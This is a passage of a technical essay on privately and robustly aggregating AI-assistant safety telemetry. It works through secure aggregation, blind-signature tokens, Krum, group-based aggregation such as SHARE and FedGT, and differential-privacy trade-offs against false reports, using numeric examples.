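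The statement reveals the phone's manufacturer and perhaps its model and software version. If the phone signs with the same key every time, the collector can also link its reports from week to week, though it cannot read them. Attestation excludes people who use old phones, modified operating systems or browsers that cannot produce a statement, so the measured rate may not apply to them. It also verifies only the software, so someone with a genuine app can still type prompts that trip the classifier all day and send an accurate report each time.

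A rate limit caps the number of reports per account in each round. Without one, an attacker whose accounts could each send ten reports would need only 11 accounts instead of 104. The IETF protocol uses report IDs to reject copies of the same report, but two new reports from one account have different IDs. Enforcing a limit therefore requires linking reports from the same account, which creates a record of who reported and when. If phones report only when a classifier fires, this record reveals when each phone's classifier fired. Having every phone report in every round, even if the report is 0, prevents this.

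Anonymous tokens limit the number of reports per account without tying reports to accounts. The developer's login system gives each account one signed token per round, and the phone attaches the token to a report that doesn't name the account. A blind signature lets the login system sign the token without seeing it.

In a toy version, arithmetic wraps around at 33. The login system signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to the 3rd power. The phone chooses 5 as its token and disguises it by multiplying by 2³ = 8, which gives 40, or 7 after wrapping around. The login system signs the 7 and returns 28. The phone divides by 2 and gets 14, which is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ = 2,744 wraps around to 5. The login system sees 7 and 28, the servers that receive the report see 5 and 14, and nothing links the two pairs. Real systems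 use numbers hundreds of digits long.

Requesting a token still reveals the user's identity to the login system. If only a few people request tokens in a given hour and report immediately, the timing can identify them. Their network addresses can also identify them unless the reports travel through a relay. A dishonest operator of the login system could also mark tokens by signing each user's with a different key, so phones need a way to confirm that everyone gets the same key.

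Tokens also make the system less robust. The developer can no longer trace a suspicious report to an account and ban that account, and users can sell their tokens. An attacker with 1,000 fake accounts receives 1,000 tokens, so tokens limit fake reports only as well as the account or device checks used to issue them.

### Comparing hidden reports with each other

A collector can also look for reports that differ too much from the rest. Many robust rules need only the distances between reports, which servers can compute from secret shares. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2020) proposes this for training updates, partly because Prio's checks cover only the range of each input.

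Their system also splits each report into two shares, one for each server. To compare two users, the servers subtract one report from the other, square the difference in each number and add up the squares. They can subtract using the shares directly, but to square the differences they use random numbers prepared in advance.

Suppose the hidden difference is 3, and the servers already hold shares of a random number, 20, and of its square, 400. They compute 3 − 20 = −17 together and reveal it to each other. This discloses nothing about the 3, because the 20 was random. Since 3 = −17 + 20, its square is

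(−17)² + 2 × (−17) × 20 + 400 = 289 − 680 + 400 = 9,

and each server can work out its own share of this sum. One server collects the distances and decides which reports to keep, and the other learns only the total of those reports. He and colleagues prove that the result is identical to what the same rule would produce from open reports.

Krum, a common rule of this type, scores each report by adding up its squared distances to its nearest neighbours. With N reports, up to A of them corrupted, it uses the N − A − 2 nearest neighbours. For the reports 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1,000, with A = 1, each score covers two neighbours. The scores are 5, 2, 2, 5 and 1,986,025, so the false report stands out. Krum picks one report with the lowest score, while multi-Krum averages several low-scoring reports.

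Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire (2023), in *ByzSecAgg*, do this with a single server by giving the shares to the users:

1. Each user cuts the report into K pieces and publishes commitments, short values that fix the pieces without revealing them.
2. Each user sends a share to every other user, who checks it against the commitments.
3. For every pair of users, each user computes a masked product from the shares and sends it to the server.
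4. The server combines these products into the true distances, even if up to A users send wrong answers.
5. The server applies multi-Krum and announces which users it has selected. The users add up their shares of the selected reports, and the server recovers only the sum.

This requires a lot of data because there are so many pairs of users. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 users and almost 50 million among 10,000. According to the formulas in *ByzSecAgg*, each of 1,000 users would send about 500,000 numbers to contribute a single flag. At 32 bytes per number, that is 16 megabytes, compared with about 224 kilobytes for pairwise masking. If the system has to withstand 100 corrupted and 100 colluding users, the server handles about 200 million numbers.

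The method makes more sense for long training updates. With a million numbers per update and 1,000 users, an earlier scheme called BREA requires each user to send about a billion numbers. ByzSecAgg with K = 100 cuts this to about 21.5 million.

In the two-server system, the phones do much less work. Uploading takes at most twice as long as it would without protection, according to He and colleagues. The servers still have to compare every pair of users, so their work grows with the square of the number of users, and the simulation had only five users, or ten pairs.

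### What the distances reveal

He and colleagues prove that the server that sees the distances learns nothing else about the reports. They consider this leak minor for large neural networks, but for safety flags the distances reveal almost everything.

The distance between two one-bit reports is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. If the classifier fired for 2% of 10,000 users, the distances divide the users into a group of 9,800 and a group of 200. Anyone who knows that firings are rare can tell that the classifier fired for the 200, so the server learns every report without seeing any of them directly.

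Longer reports are only slightly safer if some users help the server. A person can find their position on a flat map from their distances to three landmarks that don't lie on one line. Similarly, a report with d numbers is a point in d dimensions, and its distances to d + 1 known reports are generally enough to locate it exactly. If a weekly report has 20 counters, a collector with 21 fake accounts can read everyone's counters. For an update with a million numbers, it would need a million and one accounts. A developer can create accounts on its own service, although He and colleagues argue that servers have no incentive to collude with users.

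Comparing reports by distance also misses some lies, because the total distance doesn't show whether a report differs slightly in many numbers or greatly in one. Suppose each report has 100 independent counters, each with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two honest reports is then 200 on average. A liar can report the average for every counter and add 10 to one of them. The average squared distance from this report to an honest one is also 200, because the missing variation in the other counters offsets the exaggeration. Krum therefore doesn't detect that one counter is ten standard deviations too high.

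### Honest users who look like outliers

Distance rules assume that honest reports resemble each other and false ones don't, but in safety telemetry the unusual reports are often the ones that matter. Suppose multi-Krum receives 10,000 one-bit reports with a true rate of 2% and has to allow for 100 corrupted reports. It may then average at most 9,797 of them. The 9,800 zeros have the lowest scores, so it averages only zeros and returns a rate of 0%, dropping every honest firing even if no report was false.

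Counts can have the same problem. Suppose a classifier fires once a week for 97 out of 100 users, but misfires 12 times a week for each of the other 3, who are nurses asking about drug doses. The true mean is 1.33 firings per user. A filter that allows for five corrupted reports removes the nurses' reports and returns a mean of 1, so the statistics lose 27% of all firings, including the misfires that the developer most needs to find.

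No rule that uses only the reports can avoid this error entirely. Three liars could send the same numbers as three nurses, so a rule that discards the liars' reports must also discard the nurses'. The developer can set A lower, but then a smaller group of liars can influence the result.

Training has the same difficulty, since people's data differ. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Egger and Bitar, 2025) adds a step called nearest-neighbour mixing before the filter. If up to b of n users are corrupted, the system replaces each user's update with a blend of the n − b updates closest to it, including the user's own. Krum or multi-Krum then compares the blends, which differ less than the original updates.

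Egger and Bitar tested this with 40 users, 10 of them corrupted, who trained a model to recognize handwritten digits. The honest users had very different mixtures of digits. When the corrupted users reversed the sign of their updates, the model reached 52.8% accuracy with Multi-Krum alone, the rule that ByzSecAgg uses, and 61.1% when mixing was added. Under an attack designed to exploit the filter, mixing raised accuracy from 45.5% to 60.0%. Under two other attacks, the gains were 0.8 and 2.2 points, no larger than the variation between runs.

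Mixing weakens privacy and requires more communication. The server learns the distances between the blends and between the original updates, and the protocol's guarantees don't hold if the server colludes with users. The part of each user's traffic that depends on the length of the update grows with the square of the number of users, while in ByzSecAgg it grows at most in proportion to that number.

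The results measure only accuracy, so they don't show which honest users the filter dropped. The filter would still drop the nurses after mixing. With n = 100 and b = 5, each blend averages 95 reports. An ordinary user's blend contains only ordinary reports and equals 1. A nurse's blend contains the three nurses and 92 ordinary users and equals about 1.35. Krum then chooses one of the 97 identical ordinary blends and returns 1, as before. Mixing helps more when everyone is unusual in a different way, as in the digit experiment, than when a small group shares one problem.

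A developer could filter reports from medical users separately, so that nurses are compared only with other nurses. But each phone would first have to reveal that its owner works in medicine, and the three nurses would be a very small group.

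## Splitting reports into groups and comparing the totals

Filtering single reports by distance revealed nearly every safety flag to the server that saw the distances. A collector can compare the totals of small groups instead, so that it never handles one person's report alone, and a wild value spoils only one of many totals. The procedure has four steps:

1. Shuffle the n participating assistants and deal them into k groups of m.
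2. Run secure aggregation separately inside each group.
3. Reveal each group's total and nothing else.
4. Combine the k totals with a robust rule, such as the median or a trimmed mean.

Suppose 15 assistants report how often a classifier fired in a week, and one that should have reported 2 reports 1,000.

| Group | Hidden reports | Total the collector sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 6 |
| 2 | 0, 4, 1 | 5 |
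| 3 | 2, 1, 1,000 | 1,003 |
| 4 | 3, 3, 1 | 7 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 2 | 6 |

The median total is 6, or 2 firings per assistant, close to the true average of 1.93. The plain average would be 68.5. The collector can tell that something is wrong in group 3 but not which assistant caused it. If it discards the group, it loses two honest reports.

With groups of one, this method is an ordinary median of open reports and provides no privacy, while with a single group of 15 it is ordinary secure aggregation and leaves no other totals to compare. Splitting phones into groups also reduces the work for each phone under pairwise masking, because a phone exchanges keys only with the other members of its group.

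### Flags in groups of a hundred

The median of 10,000 individual flags was 0. With the same true rate of 2%, if the flags are split into 100 groups of 100, the median group total is 2, which gives the correct rate. If ten modified phones each send 1,000 instead of 0 or 1, they raise the overall average to about 102%, but they distort at most ten of the groups, and the median total is still 2.

Grouping protects much less against false values within the permitted range. If 100 of the 10,000 reports are corrupted and are all set to 1, random assignment puts at least one of them in about 63 of the groups. The median total rises to 3, so the measured rate is 3%, about the same as without grouping. No single total looks suspicious, because honest totals already vary by about 1.4 around their average. Comparing groups protects against a few reports that each distort the result a lot, but range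 checks on one-bit flags already stop those.

Grouping helps more with counts. If honest assistants average 0.5 firings a week and the range check allows counts up to 100, a group of 100 assistants normally totals about 50. One false report of 100 raises that to about 150. A developer that compares groups can therefore set a higher limit on counts, provided most groups contain no false reports.

Large groups also preserve data from unusual honest users that a filter on single reports may drop. In the nurse example, 3% of users had 12 misfires a week and everyone else had one firing, and the filter dropped the nurses. If 10,000 such users are split into groups of 100, a group typically contains three nurses. The median total is then 133, which matches the true mean of 1.33 per user. With groups of ten, about 74% contain no nurse, so the median total is 10 and the nurses' misfires are lost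 again.

### Two methods from federated learning

Velicheti, Xia and Koyejo (2021), in *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering*, applied this procedure to training updates and called it SHARE. They assume that the server follows the protocol but tries to learn private data, and that a fixed set of corrupted clients may coordinate and send anything. The fourth step can use almost any robust rule, but a rule that withstands q corrupted reports when it sees them individually is guaranteed to withstand only q/m in SHARE, because in the worst case each corrupted report affects a different group.

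In the main test, 60 clients trained a model to classify small photographs, and 12 of them used false labels. Training failed with plain averaging. It succeeded with a trimmed mean or Krum in groups of three, but accuracy fell as the groups grew. A third rule, Zeno++, matched the accuracy of training without an attack at every group size tested. Zeno++ scores each group's update against data the server already trusts, here 5% of the training data. To use it, a developer collecting safety signals would need similarly trusted data, such as reports from its own test phones.

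Velicheti and colleagues attribute the success of training with groups of three to their guarantee, but the guarantee probably doesn't cover this case. Their trimmed mean discards two thirds of its inputs, which they count as tolerating 40 corrupted clients out of 60, or 13 in groups of three. However, a trimmed mean normally discards equal numbers of high and low values, so if all the corrupted clients push in the same direction, it tolerates only 20, or six in groups of three. Twelve corrupted clients placed at random spoil about ten of the 20 groups on average, which is more than the six it can tolerate, so training probably succeeded because false labels are a mild attack.

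*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses groups, which it calls buckets, mainly to prove a tighter limit on the error. It assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which has limited spread, and that the server neither colludes with clients nor poses as one. Its theorem uses slightly more than twice as many buckets as there are corrupted clients, so those clients can affect fewer than half of the buckets.

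For a single number, the theorem's limit on the error is an unspecified constant times σ√β, plus sampling error, where σ is the standard deviation of honest reports. A flag with a 2% rate has a σ of 0.14, so with β = 1%, σ√β is 1.4 percentage points. A range check already limits the error to one percentage point. The theorem is more useful for long training updates, where the error of simpler rules grows with the length of the update.

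In the experiments, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. Two filters performed well under every attack when they examined individual updates, but did worse on bucket averages. Nine older methods, including SHARE, each failed under at least one attack. Zhu and colleagues also show how to run secure aggregation inside each bucket, and prove that a server that follows the protocol learns only the bucket averages. Such a server can't run the filters on individual updates, where they performed best.

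Li, Ngai and Voigt (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning*, tested eight robust aggregation rules against five attacks and found none that worked in every case. Some rules failed even without an attacker when clients held different kinds of data. Grouping may help with this. When Velicheti and colleagues gave each client photographs from only two of ten categories, the median and Krum failed on individual updates but did better on group averages.

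Other researchers object that grouping reveals too much. SHARE applies its robust rule to unencrypted group averages, which *Giskard* (2026) calls "inherent privacy leakage". *PRoVeFL* (2026) avoids this by applying robust rules to encrypted individual updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) still considers it unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods. Researchers also continue to develop grouping. *DSFL* (2025) combines it with two servers, and *CQSA* (2026) combines it with a quantum form of secure aggregation.

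### Who chooses the groups

A collector that chooses the groups can put one real user in a group with m − 1 fake accounts and use the subtraction attack to read that user's report.

Random assignment makes this much harder. Suppose the collector adds 10,000 fake accounts to 10,000 real ones. In groups of ten, the chance that all nine of a user's partners are fake is about 1 in 512, so the collector would expose about 20 users per round but could not choose which ones. In groups of 100, the chance is less than 1 in 10^29. However, each user would then hide among only about 50 other real people.

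Assigning users to groups at random also limits the damage dishonest users can do. If 50 dishonest users could choose among 100 groups, they could spread out and spoil 50 of them, enough to threaten the median. Random assignment would put some of them in the same groups, so they would spoil about 40 on average.

Users cannot tell from their own phones whether they were assigned to a group at random. In SHARE and in the bucketing method, the server forms the groups, and both analyses assume that it does so honestly. To make the assignment verifiable, the collector could first publish a fingerprint of the complete list of participants. A random number that no one could predict or control would then determine how to shuffle the list, and anyone with the list could repeat the shuffle. The fingerprint has to come first because a collector that already knew the number could try different fake accounts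 until the shuffle put its target in a group where every other member was fake.

Verifying the shuffle doesn't prove that the people on the list are real. That still requires device attestation or an independent check on accounts.

### Regrouping the same reports

An honest report that shares a group with a liar's may be lost if the robust rule rejects the group's total. In SHARE's test with 60 clients, 12 liars and groups of three, about 37% of honest reports share a group with a liar's. SHARE therefore shuffles the same reports into new groups several times, applies the robust rule each time and averages the results. After ten rounds, the chance that a given honest report was grouped with a liar's every time is about 1 in 20,000.

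The collector also learns more about the individual reports from each new grouping. Suppose assistants A, B, C and D send reports a, b, c and d, and the collector sees the total for every pair of reports.

| Round | First total | Second total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a + b | c + d |
| 2 | a + c | b + d |
| 3 | a + d | b + c |

Adding a + b to a + c and subtracting b + c leaves 2a, so the collector learns A's report. It can find the other three reports the same way, even though it never saw a total for fewer than two assistants.

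In general, each round gives the collector k equations in n unknowns. The totals in every round add up to the same grand total, so after the first round each new one contributes at most k − 1 independent equations. To solve for every report, the collector needs R rounds, where

1 + R(k − 1) ≥ n.

This is about m rounds when there are many groups. With 60 clients in 20 groups of three, four rounds can be enough. With 10,000 assistants in 100 groups, it takes at least 101 rounds, and possibly more because some equations may repeat information from others.

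Velicheti and colleagues address this leak. They say that the server needs at least m rounds to identify every update, and suggest choosing the number of rounds and groups accordingly. But their experiments used ten rounds by default, and several tests used groups of three. With 60 clients, that gives up to 191 independent equations for 60 unknown updates, which almost certainly reveals all of them.

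Their formula for the probability that the server can decode an update is also uninformative. It depends on the expression

1 − ((m!)^k / n!)^R.

For 60 clients in groups of three, this value is almost exactly 1 after a single round. At that point the server has only 20 separate totals and cannot work out any client's update from them. The paper leaves stronger guarantees for repeated grouping to future work.

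One-bit flags can leak much faster than the equations suggest, because a total of 0 shows that every member of the group sent a 0. If 2% of classifiers fired and each group has 100 members, an assistant whose classifier did not fire has about a 14% chance each round of being in a group with a total of 0. After 20 rounds, the collector would know that about 95% of these assistants sent a 0. About 735 assistants would remain uncertain, including all 200 whose classifiers fired.

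A phone can prevent this by sending each report to only one group. The collector then loses some honest reports in spoiled groups, but this is usually a smaller problem for telemetry than for training, because next week's reports go into new groups. A user whose weekly report hardly changes is less protected, since totals from different weeks reveal almost as much as regrouped totals from the same week.

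### Overlapping groups that locate a liar

Overlap between groups can also help identify who sent a false report. The idea comes from group testing, a way to find a few infected people in a large population by testing mixed samples. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) applies it to secure aggregation. It places each client in several groups, checks each group's total for signs of corruption, and uses the results to work out which clients are probably malicious. The server then removes those clients and securely aggregates the rest.

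For example, seven assistants could form three groups:

| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| X | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Y | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| Z | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

Each assistant belongs to a different combination of groups. If Y and Z look wrong but X looks normal, the simplest explanation is that assistant 6 lied, because it is the only one in both Y and Z but not X. Assistants 2 and 4 could produce the same pattern if both lied. The decoding method, which comes from error-correcting codes, has to compare such explanations and allow for wrong test results.

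*FedGT* needs some clean groups, because it flags all the clients if every group looks corrupted. In this example, two randomly placed liars contaminate all three groups in 12 of 21 possible cases. Larger designs can tolerate more liars. In a test with 15 clients, *FedGT* reduced the success of a label-changing attack much more than an earlier defence based on the geometric median did. But Xhemrishi and colleagues intend the method for collaborations between institutions, with up to about 50 clients. If a developer has millions of users, even a small share of liars could contaminate most groups.

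Let r be the smallest number of clients whose reports appear in any combination the server can produce by adding, subtracting and scaling the group totals. Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the server learns no more from the overlapping groups than it would from secure aggregation among r clients. In the example with seven assistants, r is 4, the size of each group, so by this measure the overlap does not weaken privacy. In the earlier example with four assistants in pairs, r falls from 2 to 1 in the third round.

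This measure doesn't account for how few values a report can take. Suppose the seven assistants send one-bit flags and only assistant 1's classifier fired. The totals for X, Y and Z are 1, 0 and 0. The two zeros mean that every assistant except assistant 1 sent a 0, so the collector knows who sent the 1, even though r is 4. These groups identify any single firing among the seven assistants.

Group testing cannot distinguish a rare lie from a rare true report, so it exposes whoever sent the unusual value in either case. Large groups do not protect the sender of a rare signal. If one of 10,000 assistants sends an alert, the totals from 14 overlapping groups of about 5,000 are enough to identify it, because each total shows whether the alert came from that group, and 14 yes/no results can distinguish 16,384 possibilities. A developer that wants to hide who triggered an alert should not use overlapping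 groups with exact totals.

### Totals that mix several groups

*HeteroSAg* (Elkordy and Avestimehr, 2020) groups users by connection speed instead of at random. Users with slow connections round their numbers more coarsely so that they send less data. Ordinary secure aggregation doesn't allow users to round differently, because the masks cancel only if everyone in a total uses the same set of possible values.

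If each group added up its reports separately, the collector would see every group's complete average. To prevent this, HeteroSAg cuts each report into as many segments as there are groups and combines different groups for each segment. With five groups, the pairings rotate like those in a round-robin tournament, leaving one group unpaired for each segment.

| Segment | Groups summed together | Group summed alone |
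|---|---|---|
| 1 | A + B, C + E | D |
| 2 | A + C, D + E | B |
| 3 | A + D, B + C | E |
| 4 | A + E, B + D | C |
| 5 | B + E, C + D | A |

The collector can isolate only one fifth of any group's average. In general, for any subset of users, it can isolate at most 2/k of the subset's average. It can still compare the totals within each segment and take their median, but because most totals combine two groups, one corrupted user can affect more honest reports. This method tolerates at most ⌈k/4⌉ − 1 corrupted users, about half as many as when each group has its own total.

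The robustness test divided 300 users into 75 groups of four and corrupted 18 users, each in a different group, which is the maximum the formula allows. The median kept accuracy close to its level without an attack, while plain averaging did badly under all three attacks tested.

If enough users disconnect, a group of four can be left with a single user, and the collector can then read a segment of that user's report. Elkordy and Avestimehr calculate that with a 10% dropout rate, the chance of this is 7 in ten million for a group of eight. By the same formula, the chance is 0.36% for a group of four. With 75 groups of four, there is about a 24% chance in each round that at least one is left with a single user. A collection system should withhold a group's total if too few members remain.

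Grouping by connection speed also makes comparisons less reliable. If a classifier makes more errors on old phones, and old phones tend to have slow connections, their group will look corrupted even though no one has tampered with its reports. Splitting a report into segments doesn't help when the report is a single safety flag, which can't be divided into meaningful pieces. A report with 20 counters can be divided, but one group's total for each counter is still visible on its own, which matters if the counter is sensitive.

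### Small groups with meaningless totals

In *Secret Sharing Sharing For Highly Scalable Secure Aggregation*, Stevens, Near and Skalka (2022) use small groups only to reduce communication. Their protocol, SHARD, splits each report into two random pieces, then adds up the first pieces in one set of groups and the second pieces in another.

| Assistant | Report | First piece | Second piece |
|---|---|---|---|
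| A | 3 | 41 | 62 |
| B | 0 | 85 | 15 |
| C | 2 | 30 | 72 |
| D | 1 | 66 | 35 |

For the first pieces, A and B form one group and C and D another, with totals of 26 and 96. For the second pieces, A is grouped with C and B with D, with totals of 34 and 50. The four totals add up to 206, which wraps around to 6, the correct sum of the reports. No single total reveals anything about its group's reports, because those reports' other pieces could be any numbers.

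This scales well. If 5% of 100 million participants are corrupted and another 5% disconnect, each participant needs to communicate with only 350 others. In a simulation with reports of 100 numbers each, the server needed less than half a second of computing time. Stevens and colleagues assume that the server doesn't create fake participants.

But a robust rule can't usefully compare SHARD's four totals, because they look random and their median would be meaningless even if everyone were honest. If B reports 97 instead of 0, its pieces and the totals that contain them still look random. The false value shows up only in the final sum, as in ordinary secure aggregation.

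Group totals can reveal the sum of some participants' reports if those participants are grouped only with one another. If A and B were together in both rounds, their group totals would be 26 and 77, which add up to 103 and wrap around to 3, the sum of their two reports. To prevent this, the protocol has to link all the honest participants through shared groups, directly or through others, so that no smaller set can be separated from the rest.

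A designer who wants robustness could break this condition on purpose. For example, 10,000 assistants could form ten separate blocks of 1,000 and run SHARD inside each one, which would give the collector ten meaningful totals to compare. The small groups inside each block would reduce communication, and the size of the block would determine how many other people's reports hide each user's own.

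## Adding noise, and what it does to false reports

Exact totals can reveal information about individuals, even when secure aggregation hides every report. Adding random noise prevents this, and differential privacy specifies how much noise is enough. Who adds the noise determines how accurate the published figure is and how much someone sending false reports can change it.

### Four places to add noise

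If users trust the collector, it can sum their exact flags and add one random number to the total before publishing it. The usual choice is Laplace noise, which becomes less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from zero. One person's flag changes the total by at most 1, so it changes the probability of any published result by at most that factor, as differential privacy requires. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 1, that is 1.41 firings, or 0.014 percentage points in the rate for 10,000 assistants. The sampling error was ten times larger, so the noise adds almost nothing to the total error.

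Users who don't trust the collector can generate the noise together inside secure aggregation. Suppose each phone adds 1 to its flag with a probability of 0.14%, subtracts 1 with the same probability, and then masks the result. About 28 of the 10,000 phones alter their flags, nobody can tell which, and the rate has an error of about 0.05 percentage points. This satisfies a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which allows the inequality to fail by a small amount δ, here less than one in a million. Only noise from honest phones protects privacy, because colluding phones can reveal theirs to the collector. Phones that drop out contribute no noise, so the designer has to include extra.

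Joint noise also loosens the range check, because an honest report can now be anything from −1 to 2 and the system has to accept any value in that range. If 1% of the reports are corrupted, they can push the measured rate from 2% up to 3.98% or down to 0.98%. The two servers in a system like Prio avoid this by checking the exact flags first, then each adding Laplace noise to its own sum. This protects the total if either server is honest, and the error is still only about 0.02 points.

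A third option is a shuffler, an intermediary that removes names and network addresses from the reports and mixes their order. Each phone might flip its flag with 1% probability. This hides little by itself, because a 1 from a known phone would almost certainly be true. But after shuffling, the true 1s are mixed with about 98 false ones, which is enough for ε = 1 with the same small δ. The error is 0.10 points. Users have to trust the shuffler not to work with the collector.

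With local noise, users need to trust only their own phones. The classic method, randomized response, has each phone send its true flag with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite flag otherwise. At ε = 1 these probabilities are 73.1% and 26.9%. The collector then receives about 2,782 ones, although only 200 classifiers fired. It would have received about 2,689 if none had. To recover the rate, it computes

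estimated rate = (share of ones − 0.269)/0.462.

The random flips alone change the number of ones by about 44 in either direction. Dividing by 0.462 magnifies this to an error of 0.96 percentage points, almost half the rate the collector is trying to measure.

| Who adds the noise | Who must be honest | Error in the rate at ε = 1 | Most that one false report can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | The collector | 0.014 points | 1 firing |
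| Phones jointly | Enough of the phones | 0.05 points | 2 firings |
| Phones, then a shuffler | The shuffler and enough of the phones | 0.10 points | 1.01 firings |
| Each phone alone | Nobody else | 0.96 points | 1.58 firings |

Randomized response would need about 46 million users to match the accuracy that a trusted collector achieves with 10,000.

Repeated collection widens the difference because privacy losses add up. Someone who contributes to 52 weekly totals at ε = 1 could have a combined ε of 52. Keeping the whole year at ε = 1 would require ε = 1/52 each week. The trusted collector's weekly error would then rise to 0.74 points, and the error from randomized response would be 52 points, too large for its weekly figure to be useful.

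Talwar and colleagues strengthen privacy by using only a random sample of phones and hiding which ones took part. If each phone takes part with probability γ, the guarantee improves from ε to ln(1 + γ(e^ε − 1)). Sampling 10% of phones, for example, reduces ε from 1 to 0.16. For typical federated-learning settings, they calculate that ε falls from about 100 to about 1. Hiding who took part also lets phones with a rare error report more often than the rest without revealing that something went wrong on them.

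But in their design the phones sample themselves, and a corrupted one can take part every time. With 10% sampling, 990 of the 9,900 honest assistants report, along with all 100 corrupted ones. If the corrupted ones all send 1, the measured rate is 11% instead of 2.98%. Limiting how often a device may report would help, but an attacker could still save up the permitted reports and send them all in one round.

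### The price of separate groups

A collector that compares group totals sees each of them, so each needs its own noise. One person's flag affects only one total, which means every total can use the full ε, with a noise variance of 2/ε². For k groups the variances add up to 2k/ε². Taking the square root and dividing by the number of reports gives

error in the overall rate = √(2k)/(εn).

Quadrupling the number of groups therefore doubles the error. At ε = 1, splitting 10,000 assistants into 100 groups gives an error of 0.14 points, which is ten times the error of a single total and about equal to the sampling error. Shuffling the same reports into new groups ten times would leave each round a tenth of the privacy budget and raise the error to 0.45 points, even after averaging the results.

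Noise also makes it harder to spot a corrupted group. Totals from honest groups of 100 already vary by about 1.4 firings, and the noise adds another 1.41. In more than a quarter of rounds, noise alone raises at least one group's total by more than 5.

Counts need more noise because each report can have a larger effect. If the range check allows up to 100 firings, the noise in each group total has a standard deviation of 141. With that much noise, one false report of 100 no longer stands out clearly in a group that normally totals 50.

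Noise that hides any one honest report also hides any one false report within the permitted range, and no better test can get around this. Suppose a test wrongly flags 1% of honest groups. Differential privacy at ε = 1 means that changing one report can raise that probability by a factor of at most 2.72, so the test catches a group with one false report at most 2.7% of the time. It could catch a group 90% of the time only if the group contained at least five false reports. Values outside the permitted range can still stand out, because the noise is not large enough to hide them.

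### How local noise helps liars

Under randomized response, the collector corrects for the random flips by counting each reported 1 as e^ε/(e^ε − 1) firings and each reported 0 as −1/(e^ε − 1), or 1.58 and −0.58 at ε = 1. The flips then balance out, so an honest phone counts as 1 on average if its classifier fired and 0 if it didn't. A dishonest phone can skip the random step and always send 1 or always send 0.

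With 100 corrupted reports among 10,000, the measured rate becomes 3.56% if they are all 1s and 1.40% if they are all 0s, compared with 2.98% and 1.98% without noise. Stronger privacy gives false reports more weight, and at ε = 0.1 a 1 counts as 10.5 firings and a 0 as −9.5. The table shows how many fake accounts an attacker has to add to 10,000 honest ones to change the expected result.

| Target | No noise | Local noise, ε = 1 | Local noise, ε = 0.1 |
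|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the rate from 2% to 3% | 104 | 65 | 10 |
| Lower the rate from 2% to 1% | 10,000 | 169 | 11 |

Local noise helps attackers most when they want a classifier to appear to fire less often than it does. Without noise, a false 0 has little effect because almost everyone honestly sends a 0, but with local noise each false 0 subtracts from the estimated total.

With 10,000 users, the ordinary error at ε = 0.1 is 10 points, which is too large for the collector to estimate the rate usefully, even if no reports are corrupted. Ten million users would reduce that error to 0.3 points, but corrupting 1% of reports could still raise the estimated rate by 10.5 points.

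A different local method would not solve the problem. Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved a limit for every protocol in which each user sends one locally private message without further interaction. For yes/no data, corrupted users can cause an error proportional to

(1/ε) × (1/√n + β).

Any private way of sending one bit is equivalent to randomized response followed by further processing, so an attack on randomized response works on every such method. In the proof, the attacker picks users at random and has them all send 1. The resulting messages look so much like those from an honest population with a higher rate that no analysis can reliably tell the two apart. The proof's constants are modest, so with 10,000 users, β = 1% and ε = 1, it guarantees only a 1 in 78 chance of an error of at least 1.6 points. It mainly shows how the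 damage grows as ε shrinks.

The damage also grows with the number of possible answers. If each assistant reports one of d categories of harm, the attack can distort the measured distribution by about β√d/ε, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. With 100 categories and ε = 1, that is about ten times the distortion the same users could cause by lying about their category and then following the protocol. Cheu and colleagues show that the obvious protocol, which sends one noisy bit for each category, increases the distortion by another factor of √d. The most resistant protocols compress each report to a single bit.

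### Making users add the noise honestly

Users who send false reports gain the extra weight by skipping the random step, so one remedy is to enforce that step. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation and point to earlier cryptographic protocols that make users draw their noise from the correct distribution.

In one simple version, the phone publishes commitments to its flag and to a secret number from 0 to 99. The collector then announces its own random number. If the sum of the two numbers, modulo 100, is less than 27, the phone must flip its flag. It then sends the resulting flag with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed the rule. The collector cannot tell whether the phone flipped the flag, because it doesn't know the phone's number.

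The phone has to commit to its flag before it receives the collector's number. Otherwise a liar who wanted to send 1 could first learn whether the flag would be flipped, then choose the flag that would produce a 1. Even with the commitment, a liar could disconnect whenever the result was 0. The collector would need to limit repeated dropouts, which are also common among honest phones.

If the enforcement works, a user can still lie about the flag, but a false 1 adds only one firing on average. Enforcement does not make the honest reports more accurate. Shuffling and cryptographic computation between several servers limit the effect of false reports and also make the honest ones more accurate, since they need much less noise for the same privacy. Cheu and colleagues therefore see their result as a reason to develop these methods.

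### When privacy brings robustness

With a trusted collector, privacy and robustness can support each other, because both require that changing a few reports has little effect on the result. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) showed that robust estimators are a good starting point for private ones. Later theorems made the connection precise in both directions.

Georgiev and Hopkins (2022) proved in *Privacy Induces Robustness* that a private method that almost never fails must also tolerate some corrupted reports, because each changed report can multiply the probability of failure by at most e^ε. Suppose a trusted collector adds Laplace noise at ε = 1 to the total from 10,000 assistants, and a failure means the rate is off by more than one percentage point. Without corruption, the probability of failure is e^−100. With 50 corrupted reports, it is at most e^50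 × e^−100 = e^−50, which is still negligible. With 100 corrupted reports, or 1% of the total, the bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

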